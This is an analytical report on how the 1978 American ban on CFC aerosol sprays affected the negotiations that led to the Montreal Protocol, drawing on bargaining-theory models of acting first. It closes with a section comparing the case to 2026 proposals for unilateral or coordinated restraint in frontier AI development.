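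The Europeans were right to suspect a commercial interest, however. DuPont had a patented process and strong research laboratories, and it expected higher profits from the new chemicals. ICI had some of the same advantages, so Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the American and European producers had the same long-term interests. The Europeans did not yet see it that way in 1986.

The aerosol ban probably made European producers more suspicious of American companies. Those companies had already replaced CFCs in sprays, so it was easy to believe they had replacements for other uses. The ban also gave European producers an example to avoid, and Militello reports that they pointed to the losses American producers had suffered from early regulation. They could also expect to benefit if the talks failed, because the United States would then have to restrict its own companies again. By early 1987 the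 European producers had reluctantly accepted some limit on world CFC output, but only at a level that let them keep growing.

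## The negotiations from 1983 to 1987

When governments began to discuss limits on CFCs, the aerosol ban gave the United States a proposal that would cost it little, but it also gave European governments a reason to refuse. From 1983 to 1986 the United States and its allies, most of which had already restricted CFC sprays, asked other countries to do the same. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, proposed limits that its own producers already met. The talks progressed only when both sides turned to overall limits on CFCs, which the ban had made harder for the United States to meet.

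### Why few governments followed the American ban

Europe's CFC-producing countries had more to lose from a spray ban than the United States did, because they relied more heavily on sprays (73 percent of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales in 1976, against 48 percent). European firms also had large export markets. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985), they sold 83,578 tonnes of the two chemicals outside the Community in 1976, about a quarter of their total sales, and 103,420 tonnes in 1984, about a third. A domestic spray ban need not have affected exports of the chemicals themselves, but the British government treated the two as connected. Rowlands cites a 1975 warning by Denis Howell, a British environment minister, that banning CFC sprays might badly hurt the country's trade balance.

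European factories also had spare capacity. Many of a chemical factory's costs are fixed, so one that is already partly idle soon loses money if its sales fall further. Rowlands argues that cuts would therefore have hurt European firms sooner than American ones, which he describes as running almost full. That contrast may hold for the mid-1970s but is doubtful after 1978, when the loss of spray sales had left American factories partly idle too.

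British and French officials also distrusted American motives. In the early 1970s scientists had warned that supersonic aircraft might damage the ozone layer, and the United States had granted only limited landing rights to Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. Both governments suspected that the US government was protecting its own aircraft makers. Rowlands reports that they saw the alarm over CFCs as another way to sabotage Concorde, and he cites Morrisette's description of their anger at American "environmental neocolonialism".

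The American ban created none of these obstacles. Europe would probably have resisted spray limits in the late 1970s whatever the United States had done.

In March 1980 the Community adopted the freeze on capacity and the 30 percent cut in spray use that the Commission had proposed in 1979. West Germany favored stronger rules, but the member governments had to decide unanimously, so Britain and France could block them. Benedick, whom Rowlands quotes, called the 30 percent cut "a trivial target" because spray sales had already fallen almost that far.

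The European Commission's yearly figures are slightly more favorable to the decision. Spray sales were 23 percent below their 1976 level in 1979, the last full year before the decision, and did not reach 28.5 percent below it until 1980. Still, sales had been falling by six to eight points a year, so the Community was on course to meet the target without any rule. They were 34 percent below the 1976 level in 1981, but then the decline almost stopped, and in 1984 they were 35 percent below it.

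### The American turn of 1983

In January 1982 UNEP brought together a working group to draft a framework treaty on the ozone layer. Finland, Norway and Sweden wanted to add binding limits on CFCs, and they wrote the draft that the group considered in October 1983, according to the list of documents in UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985). The United States did not sponsor that draft. Sunstein dates American support for international controls to 1983. By October 1984 the United States was sponsoring a revised draft with Canada and the three Nordic countries, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1984) on that month's session. These countries and Switzerland became known as the Toronto Group.

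The administration was hostile to regulation, yet it backed binding limits on CFCs. This may be partly because Ruckelshaus replaced Gorsuch at the EPA in 1983. The proposal also required almost no change from the United States. The draft called for an 80 percent cut in CFC use in sprays within four years, and the United States had already cut its own by about 95 percent.

The administration's behavior at home suggests the low cost was important. If the EPA had changed its position only because it now took the science more seriously, it should have wanted new limits on refrigerants, foams and solvents too. It proposed none, and in 1984 the NRDC sued the agency to make it act.

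In 1987, once American proposals covered those other uses, officials inside the administration tried to reverse them and to dismiss Benedick as chief negotiator. By Benedick's account, they played down the danger and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. President Reagan decided in favor of strong controls. The earlier spray proposal had given such officials much less to object to because it required nothing new from American companies.

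This is probably the best evidence from the negotiations that the ban helped. Without the ban, the administration would have had to accept a new federal rule on sprays before it could ask other countries for one. That rule might not have cost much by 1983, because cheaper propellants would have continued to spread, but the administration avoided rules of that sort. The ban therefore probably allowed the United States to support numerical limits about three years before it was ready to accept new costs.

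### Two proposals that cost their sponsors little

The spray proposal met strong resistance. At a session in Vienna in January 1984, experts split about evenly on whether it was too early to draft any limits, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1984). Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Greece and Chile suggested that scientists first study the substances involved for three to five years, while companies followed a code of conduct.

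A year later the Community had its own proposal, based on its 1980 decision. The European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (27 February 1985) compares that proposal with the Toronto Group's latest draft, which now let each country choose among four options.

| | Toronto Group | European Community |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | One of: an 80 percent cut in CFC use in sprays; a ban on non-essential CFC sprays; a 70 percent cut in sprays with a freeze on production capacity; or a 20 percent cut in all CFC use | A freeze on capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, with a 30 percent cut in their use in sprays |
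| Baseline year | The year of highest use before the treaty | 1976 |
| Time allowed for cuts | Four to six years | Two years |
| What the sponsors had already done | The United States had cut CFC use in sprays by about 95 percent | The Community had cut it by about 35 percent and frozen its capacity |
| Growth still allowed | Under the first two options, unlimited growth in refrigeration, foams and solvents | Growth in output until factories were full |

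The European Commission called the Toronto Group's plan "a multi-option to disaster". Its best argument was that growth in other uses of CFCs would offset cuts in sprays. Sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for sprays had halved between 1976 and 1983, but sales for other uses had grown by 4.5 percent a year. The Commission calculated that if spray sales stayed flat and other uses grew by only 3 percent a year, total output would reach 1.8 million tonnes before 2030, about three times the 1983 level. Even if every CFC spray had disappeared in 1983, growth of 3 percent a year in other uses would have brought total sales back to the 1983 level in about thirteen years.

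A limit on factories was also easier to enforce, because only a few companies made CFCs, while many thousands used them. The Commission pointed out that the four options could undermine one another. A country that limited its own use could still produce as much as it liked for export to countries that had restricted only sprays.

The Toronto Group's best reply was that the Community's limit was too high to have any effect for years. The Community defined capacity as what its factories could produce if they ran around the clock on every day they could operate. That came to 480,000 tonnes a year, while actual output in 1983 was about 310,000 tonnes. The Commission itself estimated that European producers might not reach the limit until 2000. If the rest of the world had the same margin, output could rise by 55 percent. The American expert at the January 1985 session warned that irreparable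 damage might occur before the limit restricted output, and that countries would then have to cut the uses that were hardest to replace. The Canadian expert added that sprays already had effective alternatives that cost less than CFCs, while those for refrigeration and foams were expensive.

The Community's spray target was no more demanding. A 30 percent cut from the 1976 level would have allowed it about 124,000 tonnes a year, 8 percent more than it used for sprays in 1984.

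Each side's criticism of the other's proposal was correct. The spray limits would have reduced emissions soon but left the growing uses unrestricted, while the production capacity cap would have restrained growth only in the distant future.

The two proposals were closer than the argument suggested. The Toronto Group's third option combined a freeze on capacity with a 70 percent cut in sprays, and the Community offered a freeze on capacity with a 30 percent cut. The fourth option might have suited the Community even better. The Commission's sales figures for CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 and CFC-114 imply that a 20 percent cut from the 1976 total would have required the Community to use about 18 percent less than in 1984. It could have done that by giving up just under 40 percent of its CFC sprays.

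The Community also objected that the plan was unfair. Its expert said in January 1985 that the Toronto Group's proposal still amounted to a ban on CFC sprays and "did not imply any effort on the part of those countries" to limit production. The American expert openly defended the plan as a way to reward governments for past action. UNEP's record of this exchange is the clearest evidence that the ban weakened the American position, because the Community wanted the United States to make a new sacrifice instead of getting credit for an old one. However, the Community was hardly offering a new sacrifice itself, so unfairness was probably not its main reason for refusing.

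Both sides could cite the American experience as evidence. At the October 1984 session, some experts complained that cutting spray use by 80 percent in four years was too fast. Another replied that his country had done more than that without harm. UNEP does not name the country, though the description fits the United States. One expert then cited the ICF study of American savings to argue that no protocol was necessary, because market forces alone might lead companies to give up CFCs. Others answered that markets differed between countries and did not work so automatically. Most speakers preferred the draft sponsored by the United States as a basis for further work, but the Community, whose agreement mattered most, did not change its position.

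### From Vienna to Leesburg

Neither side gave way before the Vienna conference of March 1985, so the Vienna Convention contained no limits on CFCs. The day before the conference ended, an informal group of negotiators proposed that countries control their emissions in the meantime by any means available, "including controls on production or use". This wording, from UNEP's *Revised Draft Resolution on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), would have let each side keep its existing policy. The conference also called for further work on a protocol, and governments arranged two workshops for 1986 on ways of controlling CFCs.

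At the first meeting, in Rome in late May 1986, the Toronto Group still wanted limits on aerosol sprays and the Europeans would still discuss only a cap on production. Rowlands quotes an account that UNEP published later, which calls the meeting "a grave disappointment, characterised by bad temper and disagreement".

The deadlock eased in early September 1986 at the second workshop, in Leesburg, Virginia. Discussion moved from sprays to a limit on total CFC emissions, which would let each country choose which uses to cut. The European delegations were delighted, according to Rowlands. He adds, citing an interview with Peter Usher of UNEP, that countries outside the Toronto Group then seemed less worried about an American plot to win market share. Later that month the American CFC industry endorsed a limit on growth.

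This is good evidence that the spray proposal had become an obstacle. It had occupied the talks for almost three years, and the atmosphere improved once negotiators set it aside. The ban probably contributed to the delay, because it made the proposal so attractive to the United States.

The size of that contribution is hard to judge. The Nordic countries had proposed limits before the United States joined them, so the talks might have begun with sprays anyway. The Community also did not accept deep cuts immediately after the spray proposal was dropped. And an American offer of overall limits in 1984 would have required the administration to accept new rules at home, which it was then unwilling to do, so without a spray proposal the United States might have made no proposal at all in those years.

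### What a 50 percent cut required of each side

Overall limits treated all uses of CFCs alike, so countries that still had CFC sprays could make the cheapest cuts first. If each side had to halve its use from a late-1980s level, giving up every CFC spray would have achieved most of Europe's cut but little of the American one, because sprays made up 45 percent of European use and 4 percent of American use in 1988.

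| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the baseline year | 100 | 100 |
| Cut required | 50 | 50 |
| Part that sprays could supply | 45 | 4 |
| Part that had to come from other uses | 5 | 46 |
| Resulting cut in other uses | 9 percent | 48 percent |

The European share seems reliable, since the European Commission's figures for four CFCs imply that sprays made up 47 percent of the Community's use in 1984. Both sides would have kept a few essential sprays, and growth in refrigeration and other uses before 1998 would have made the cuts harder. But these details are too small to matter to the comparison, because outside sprays the United States had to make a cut more than five times as deep as Europe's.

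An earlier baseline year would not have solved this problem for the United States. Growth in other uses had already canceled the fall in its total CFC use, so a 50 percent cut measured from 1974 would have required about the same reduction. That reduction was difficult because the CFCs the country still used were hard to replace. Only a separate limit on sprays would have given the United States credit for its ban, and negotiators had dropped that idea.

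The United States had the fewest cheap cuts left, yet it asked for the deepest ones, which suggests that having few cheap options had not made it reluctant. In April 1987 the American delegation proposed a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by step-by-step reductions until CFCs remained only in limited uses with no commercial substitute. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that the Community would accept a freeze and an automatic cut of 20 percent, with any further reductions to depend on later reviews.

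The recorded objection to using 1986 as the baseline year came from the Soviet Union, which wanted a year after the treaty took effect. On the hindrance view, the United States would have delayed the talks by arguing about the baseline, but the April 1987 record shows no sign of this.

The Community, by contrast, could easily have made its 20 percent cut entirely from sprays, by giving up less than half of those that still used CFCs. Rowlands writes that European officials recognized this advantage, and that it was one reason they came to find limits tolerable. If he is right, the American ban unintentionally helped the talks, since European producers could accept equal percentage cuts knowing that their American rivals faced the harder task. In *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, McDonald (1989) also noted that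 other countries might meet the early cuts simply by restricting sprays, while the United States could not.

### What moved the Community in 1987

The ozone hole did not quickly change European policy, although it is the most famous explanation for the treaty. British scientists reported in May 1985 that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. A year later, in Rome, the Community's position was the same. Benedick says that the British government, which still opposed strong controls, stopped paying for the mission that had found the hole, and that American chemical manufacturers paid instead.

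He also recalls that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. The expedition that implicated CFCs announced its first results about two weeks after the treaty was signed.

The hole still added to the pressure for an agreement. In his oral history for ADST, Reinstein, the American negotiator, calls it one of the big events affecting the talks. It worried countries far from the equator, such as the Nordic countries and New Zealand, and the American CFC industry mentioned the hole when endorsing limits. These effects would have been much the same without the aerosol ban. The hole probably made governments more willing to act before they had proof, without determining what they agreed to.

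Agreement among scientists had a more direct effect on the negotiations. In February 1987, European and American delegates left a session in Vienna with quite different predictions of ozone loss. UNEP then invited leading modelers to Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Each group ran its own model on the same nine scenarios, ranging from moderate to severe limits on CFCs. The results were very similar, for the most part differing by less than each model's margin of error. In these runs, a true worldwide freeze on emissions would keep ozone loss below 2 percent by 2050, and controls on CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone did not appear sufficient.

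Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told delegates later that month that nobody could now oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed. The Community announced its offer of a 20 percent cut at the same session and credited a draft by the chairman of the talks with helping it re-examine its position, so the Würzburg results may have been only part of the reason for the offer. By then, delegates were arguing about models, costs and trade, and none of the opening statements in UNEP's record mentions the American ban.

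American threats also changed the Community's calculations. European officials feared that if the talks failed, the United States would limit CFCs alone and restrict imports from countries that did not. According to Rowlands, American officials made that threat explicit in February 1987. Import restrictions would have made it costly for other countries to refuse limits on CFCs, whereas the 1978 ban had put little pressure on them.

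The ban may have made the threat more believable, since the United States had already restricted CFCs without waiting for other countries. But European officials had more immediate reasons to take the threat seriously, because Congress was considering new laws and the EPA faced a court deadline.

Britain and France held out until the summer of 1987. Their governments worked closely with the main producers, and Benedick says his delegation came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, the French CFC maker. According to a study that Rowlands quotes, the British government softened its position only after ICI had dropped its total opposition to further cuts. The French government's wish for a greener policy eventually outweighed its economic concerns. West Germany's delegate had already called in April for immediate worldwide action to severely restrict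 all CFC emissions.

### The terms agreed in Montreal

Negotiators still had to decide what the limits would apply to. The Community wanted to control only production, while the United States and most other countries wanted to control consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The difference mattered because the Community exported a third of the CFCs it made in 1984. At that rate, if it made 100 units, it would keep 67 for its own use. If the treaty halved production alone, the Community could stop exporting and keep all 50 units it still made. Its own use would then fall by only a quarter, while countries that had bought its exports would lose their supply.

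Reinstein says that he and a friend in the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner, in which the treaty would control both production and consumption. Both men had instructions not to give way, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it. Reinstein then had to overcome objections from the EPA, which wanted a harder line. In the final text, the limits on production were slightly looser than those on consumption, so European exports did not have to shrink as fast.

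The size of the cuts grew out of the April draft, which added a possible further cut of 30 percent to the agreed 20. Governments had disagreed about whether a majority would have to approve the extra cut, or whether it would happen automatically unless two-thirds of them voted to stop it. McDonald lists the final schedule:

- From 1 July 1989, countries would hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels.
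- By 1 July 1993, they would reduce both to 80 percent of those levels.
- By 1 July 1998, they would reduce both to 50 percent.
- From 1992, they would also freeze three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, at 1986 levels.

The treaty limited the combined total of CFCs, with the amount of each weighted by how much ozone it destroyed compared with CFC-11. A country could therefore choose which CFCs and which uses to cut. This suited Japan, whose electronics industry depended on CFC-113 as a solvent, and it allowed Europe to begin by cutting aerosol sprays.

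Other terms dealt with countries that might not have joined. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year could delay the cuts by ten years. The Soviet Union could finish factories it was already building. Members would stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and planned later restrictions on products containing the chemicals. Reinstein says the trade restrictions were meant to show countries such as South Korea that they would not gain commercially by staying out.

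The United States worried about foreign competitors until the end of the negotiations. In September 1987, days before the signing, it proposed that the treaty take effect only after every country that made at least 10 percent of the world's CFCs had ratified it. American officials said this would protect their industries from rivals outside the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. Canada, France and several other countries objected because Japan or the Soviet Union could then have blocked the treaty alone. Under the existing draft, the limits could have begun once the United States and one other major producer had ratified. The final text required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so the limits could not bind the United States until most of the world's other large users had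 accepted them.

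## What bargaining theory says about acting first

Economists have built formal models of a country that cuts its pollution before others agree to do the same. In the simplest models, the other countries respond by cutting less. In other models, they cut more, because the early action lowers their costs or convinces them that cutting is cheap. *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, 2018) collects reactions of both kinds. Most of this work concerns climate change, but the reasoning also applies to CFCs, since each country's emissions affect everyone.

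### Why other countries may cut less

Michael Hoel's *Global Environmental Problems* (1991) sets out the standard model, in which two countries choose how much to cut emissions. Both benefit from the total cut, but each pays only for its own share. One country also values cuts for reasons beyond its own costs and benefits, so it cuts more than it would out of self-interest alone.

Suppose Country A and Country B each gain 12T − T²/2 from total cuts of T, and each bears a cost of c² for its own cut of c. A self-interested country keeps cutting until its benefit from one more unit, 12 − T, equals the cost of that unit, 2c. So if A cuts by a, B does best to cut by (12 − a)/3. When both countries follow this rule, each cuts 3 and has a net gain of 45. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither country can do better by changing its own cut alone. A treaty under which each cuts 4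 would raise both net gains to 48.

Now suppose that A commits itself to a cut of 5 before any talks.

| Situation | A's cut | B's cut | Total | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts separately | 3 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| Equal treaty | 4 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 48 |
| A commits to 5 and B responds | 5 | 2.33 | 7.33 | 36.1 | 55.7 |
| The same, but A's action halves B's costs | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 40.9 | 59.8 |

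A's two extra units raise the total by only 1.33, because B does less. This leaves A worse off than if it had done nothing, while B is better off than it would be under the equal treaty, so B refuses to sign.

Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, also summarizes Hoel as finding that total emissions fall by less than the early cut at best, and rise at worst. They cannot rise in the third row of the table, where B offsets only a third of A's extra effort. They can rise if the countries negotiate later, because A's commitment changes what each country would get if the talks failed. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their own government into cutting alone.

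After country A cuts its CFC use, country B cuts less only if further cuts then seem less valuable to it. If each tonne of CFCs did the same harm regardless of the total, B would not change its plans. The closest historical example of further cuts seeming less valuable is the early 1980s, when officials worried less about ozone because world production had stopped growing. But the American ban accounted for at most about 14 percent of 1977 production, and European spray use fell by 35 percent between 1976 and 1984. If European governments did less because of the ban, the effect was too small to stop that decline.

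Falling prices can also undo an early cut. Greaker, Golombek and Hoel (2018) explain in *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries* that when some countries burn less fossil fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more. This probably mattered little for CFCs because they were expensive to ship. Idle American factories kept prices down for American users without making CFCs much cheaper in Europe.

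### Early commitment and failed talks

A's commitment also reduces what the two countries can gain from a treaty. In the example, the equal treaty would have added 6 to their combined net gains. Once A is committed to 5, the best remaining deal raises B's cut from 2.33 to 3.5 and adds only 2.7 to their combined net gains. B would lose about 2 by accepting, so A would have to pay B at least that much.

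Two countries that knew each other's costs could still agree on such a payment. *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Konrad and Thum 2014) finds that an early commitment makes agreement less likely when countries do not know each other's costs.

*To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) reports a laboratory test of a version of the model. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to contribute to a common project. A contribution is worth 10 to each player and costs the contributor 10 plus a private extra amount, so neither gains by contributing alone. A makes B a single offer that includes a payment in either direction. If B accepts, both must contribute.

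If the players' extra costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a player who has not yet contributed does best to ask B to pay it half of its own extra cost to contribute, and B accepts three quarters of the time. A player already committed to contributing can only pay B to join, and its best offer is 5, which B accepts half the time. The uncommitted player also has more to lose if talks fail, so it bargains less aggressively.

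In the experiment, 72 percent of pairs agreed when A had no commitment and 36 percent when A had one. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when players could still choose to contribute after B had rejected an offer. When they could also chat for three minutes beforehand, agreement rose in both groups and the gap became significant again. The experimenters imposed the commitment on A, so the results don't show whether a voluntary one would have earned more goodwill.

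This is the best theoretical support for the hindrance view, and it describes the spray proposal of 1983–86 fairly well, because the United States was asking for a cut it had already made. The model fits the talks of 1987 less well, because it treats A's whole contribution as already made. The American ban covered only sprays, so the United States could still offer cuts in refrigerants, foams and solvents.

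The result also depends on how the model represents the talks. *Climate Policies with Private Information* (Helm and Wirl 2016) assumes that countries hide how much they would pay to protect the climate, and it takes a more favorable view of early commitment. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole 2010) argues that waiting also has strategic drawbacks, because countries that expect a negotiation pollute more beforehand to improve their bargaining position. If the United States had kept CFC sprays legal to trade away in negotiations, European governments might have had more reason to protect their own.

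### When acting first lowers other countries' costs

Hoel later reached a more hopeful result with Rolf Golombek. In *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, they drop the assumption that each country's technology is fixed. A country that has to cut emissions develops better ways of doing so, and some of that knowledge spreads abroad. This gives other countries a reason to cut more, and Golombek and Hoel identify cases in which it outweighs the reason to cut less, though they do not claim that it always does.

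In the example, B cuts more than its original 3 only if its costs fall by more than a third. If they fall by half, B cuts 3.5 and the total exceeds what the equal treaty would have achieved. Even then, A's net gain is only 40.9, compared with 45 if it had never acted. A breaks even only if its action lowers B's costs by 80 percent. Early action can therefore benefit the environment and other countries even when it leaves the country that takes it worse off.

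The savings also have to reach the other country. If only A's costs fall by half, A cuts 4.8 in its own interest and B cuts 2.4. Greaker and colleagues report that, for this reason, some models imply that rich countries should spend more on technology that poorer countries can use and less on technology that helps only themselves.

The aerosol ban probably lowered European costs a little by making substitute propellants cheaper. Nobody seems to have measured by how much, but hydrocarbons were already cheap, so their price had little room to fall. The ban did little to lower costs for refrigerants, foams and solvents.

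### Early action as a signal

A country can also influence others by showing them something they did not know. In Brandt's model, every country faces the same cost of cutting emissions, but nobody knows whether that cost is high or low until one country pays to find out. If the cost is low, that country wants the others to know, because they will then cut more. In the example, if cutting turned out to cost both countries half as much as they had thought, each would cut 4 without any treaty.

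Other countries cannot check whether a country has really found that cutting is cheap. A country that found it expensive would also want its neighbors to believe it was cheap. A country with low costs therefore has to cut so much that no country with high costs would copy it. The others then believe it and increase their own cuts.

Cutting first to signal low costs is worthwhile only if different countries' costs are related closely enough. If costs are unrelated, a country may instead cut less than it otherwise would, to look like a high-cost country and push the work onto others.

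Brandt also points out that the country most likely to act first is the one that expects the strongest response. That country has probably overestimated the response and will be disappointed, much as the winner of an auction has often bid too much. In 1978, the FDA answered those who wanted to wait for other countries by saying that concern was already widespread abroad. This may be an example of such an overestimate, but the agency was mainly trying to protect Americans and did not claim that Europe would follow.

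Brandt offers CFCs as the classic case in which countries' costs are related, citing an account that cheap American substitutes saved the 1987 talks. The timing does not support this account, since the main substitute for CFC-12 in refrigeration was still years from commercial production when governments signed. Aerosol sprays are a better example, but the ban revealed little about them that European companies could not already find out. CFC-free cans were already common, and the price of butane, an alternative propellant, was public.

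An early cut might instead reveal how much damage a government expects. Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, show that when governments have private information about the damage to their own countries, they may use their emission levels to signal it. The American forecasts of ozone loss were public, so the ban could add only evidence of how seriously Washington took them. This evidence was not very strong, because a mildly concerned government might also have banned something so cheap to replace.

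Some recent evidence supports the idea that countries learn from each other. Melnick (2025) finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together, the opposite of what Hoel's simple model predicts, and attributes this to governments watching how green policies turn out elsewhere. A shared cause, such as falling prices for clean technology, could also produce this pattern.

### Whether the ban was a sacrifice

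Hoel's model and Konrad and Thum's both assume that an early cut costs a country more than it gets back. Whether that was true of CFC cuts is disputed. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested whether countries reduced their CFC emissions in the late 1980s by about as much as self-interest would predict, and concluded that they did. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, attributes most of the differences between countries in these cuts to national income and two measures of what their citizens valued. On this view, the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that governments were willing to make anyway.

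The data are a serious weakness. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that the emission figures were largely estimates and showed bigger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP. The estimation method may also have created some of the apparent link between income and cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time were working from the same figures. That is a fair point about what governments believed, but it does not establish how much they cut.

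Other economists disagree with the conclusion itself. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had made a real difference. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, rejected free riding as a motive after studying which countries ratified the treaty.

These studies all concern the period around the treaty, so they cannot show whether the United States gave anything up in 1978. The EPA's forecasts suggest that it gave up little. Under the highest forecast of companies' losses and the lowest forecast of consumers' savings, the country would have lost about $209 million a year for four years, before counting any benefit to health. A later estimate of the savings was well above that lowest forecast. The country as a whole probably made no sacrifice,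 although DuPont and the other CFC producers did.

In Konrad and Thum's model, one country believes that the other will contribute nothing if the talks fail. European governments had less reason to believe that Americans would keep using CFC sprays without an agreement, since many companies had switched before any federal rule and the alternatives were cheaper. This weakens the argument that the United States gave up a bargaining chip. A threat to keep using the sprays might have become believable after 1981, because the Reagan administration would probably have left them legal, but that administration was unlikely to offer a ban in exchange for anything.

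### Why cheap substitutes did not persuade Europe

Greaker and colleagues argue that leading by example, by showing other countries that a cut is cheap, brings them along only if the cost is low enough that they would want to make the cut even without a treaty. They doubt that a low-carbon society had met this condition by 2018. Cutting CFC sprays seems to have met it by the early 1980s, yet the largest producing countries in Europe still did not ban them.

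The likely reason is that the model treats each country as a single decision-maker acting for its average citizen, an assumption Greaker and colleagues make openly. In Britain, shoppers would have received the savings, while ICI, which had influence with the government, would have borne the losses. American experience did not reassure ICI, because the more easily hydrocarbons replaced CFCs, the more certain it was that a ban would destroy the market for CFC propellants.

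Brandt's second version of the signalling model adds lobbying by an industry group that wants no cuts and an environmental group that wants deep ones. The industry group lobbies harder when costs are high, so evidence of low costs leads it to lobby less and the government to cut more. This works if the companies that lobby are the ones that would pay for the substitute, but the CFC makers had nothing to gain from a cheap propellant that they did not sell.

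### Public attention and trade threats

The models also take each country's concern about pollution as given, although the ozone hole increased it. In the example, B's first unit of cuts is worth about 12 to it. If new evidence raised that value to 14, B would go back to cutting 3 even after A had committed to 5. So a fairly small increase in B's concern would cancel the whole effect that worried Hoel. Conversely, if the ban had made Americans complacent, it could have done more harm than the models suggest, but the evidence that it made them complacent is weak.

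Trade threats change the calculation more directly. Once A has committed to 5, B gains about 7.7 more by staying out than it would under the equal treaty. If A could make B lose more than that by blocking its exports, B would sign. The American threat of import restrictions in 1987 and the treaty's trade rules both worked this way.

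## What the case implies for unilateral AI restraint

The argument over acting first has returned with artificial intelligence. During 2026, executives, employees and critics of the AI industry proposed limits on frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, but disagreed about whether a company or country should slow down before its rivals agree to. Writers on AI who cite the ozone precedent mean the Montreal Protocol. None of those discussed below mentions the aerosol ban, so the comparison with it is this report's inference from the history.

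### Who wants restraint, and on what terms

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a later slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. They reasoned that no company or country could slow AI down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

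In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to slow down now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. The law would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and let government and industry govern the overall pace. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

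The speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps build the next. Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

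OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026), who describes the proposal in the opinion article *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports limits but thinks only a global agreement would work.

Others want courts or governments to stop frontier development. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). More than 50,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (AI Safety Newsletter). Miotti (2026), in *Governments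 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without waiting for another warning.

People who favor such a halt often want to keep narrow tools, which do one kind of task. A related plan would also keep existing general models. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes this plan, which comes from a report by a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. The new chips would gradually replace most or all of the existing stock.

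The closest AI counterpart to the 1978 ban is "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), an idea the blogger Scott Alexander named in order to oppose it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, which says that companies that take the danger seriously should stop whether or not they expect the race to continue, and that a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China carries on. The aerosol ban was much milder because it covered only one use of CFCs.

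### Limits on the visible part of AI

The aerosol ban ended the CFC use that people saw every day, but growth in refrigeration, foams and solvents later canceled out the reduction. There is little evidence that the ban calmed the American public.

The visible part of AI development is the public release of new models. Outsiders cannot easily see a company's researchers using an unreleased model to build its successor. A company that delayed releases but kept using new models internally would be restricting the visible part while the hidden part grew. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A freeze on releases alone would not affect that acceleration.

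Anthropic has recently paused general releases of new frontier models. It has also delayed the full internal use of one, and its 14-day wait applies to internal research. Its limits are better aimed than the spray ban was in that they cover internal use as well as releases.

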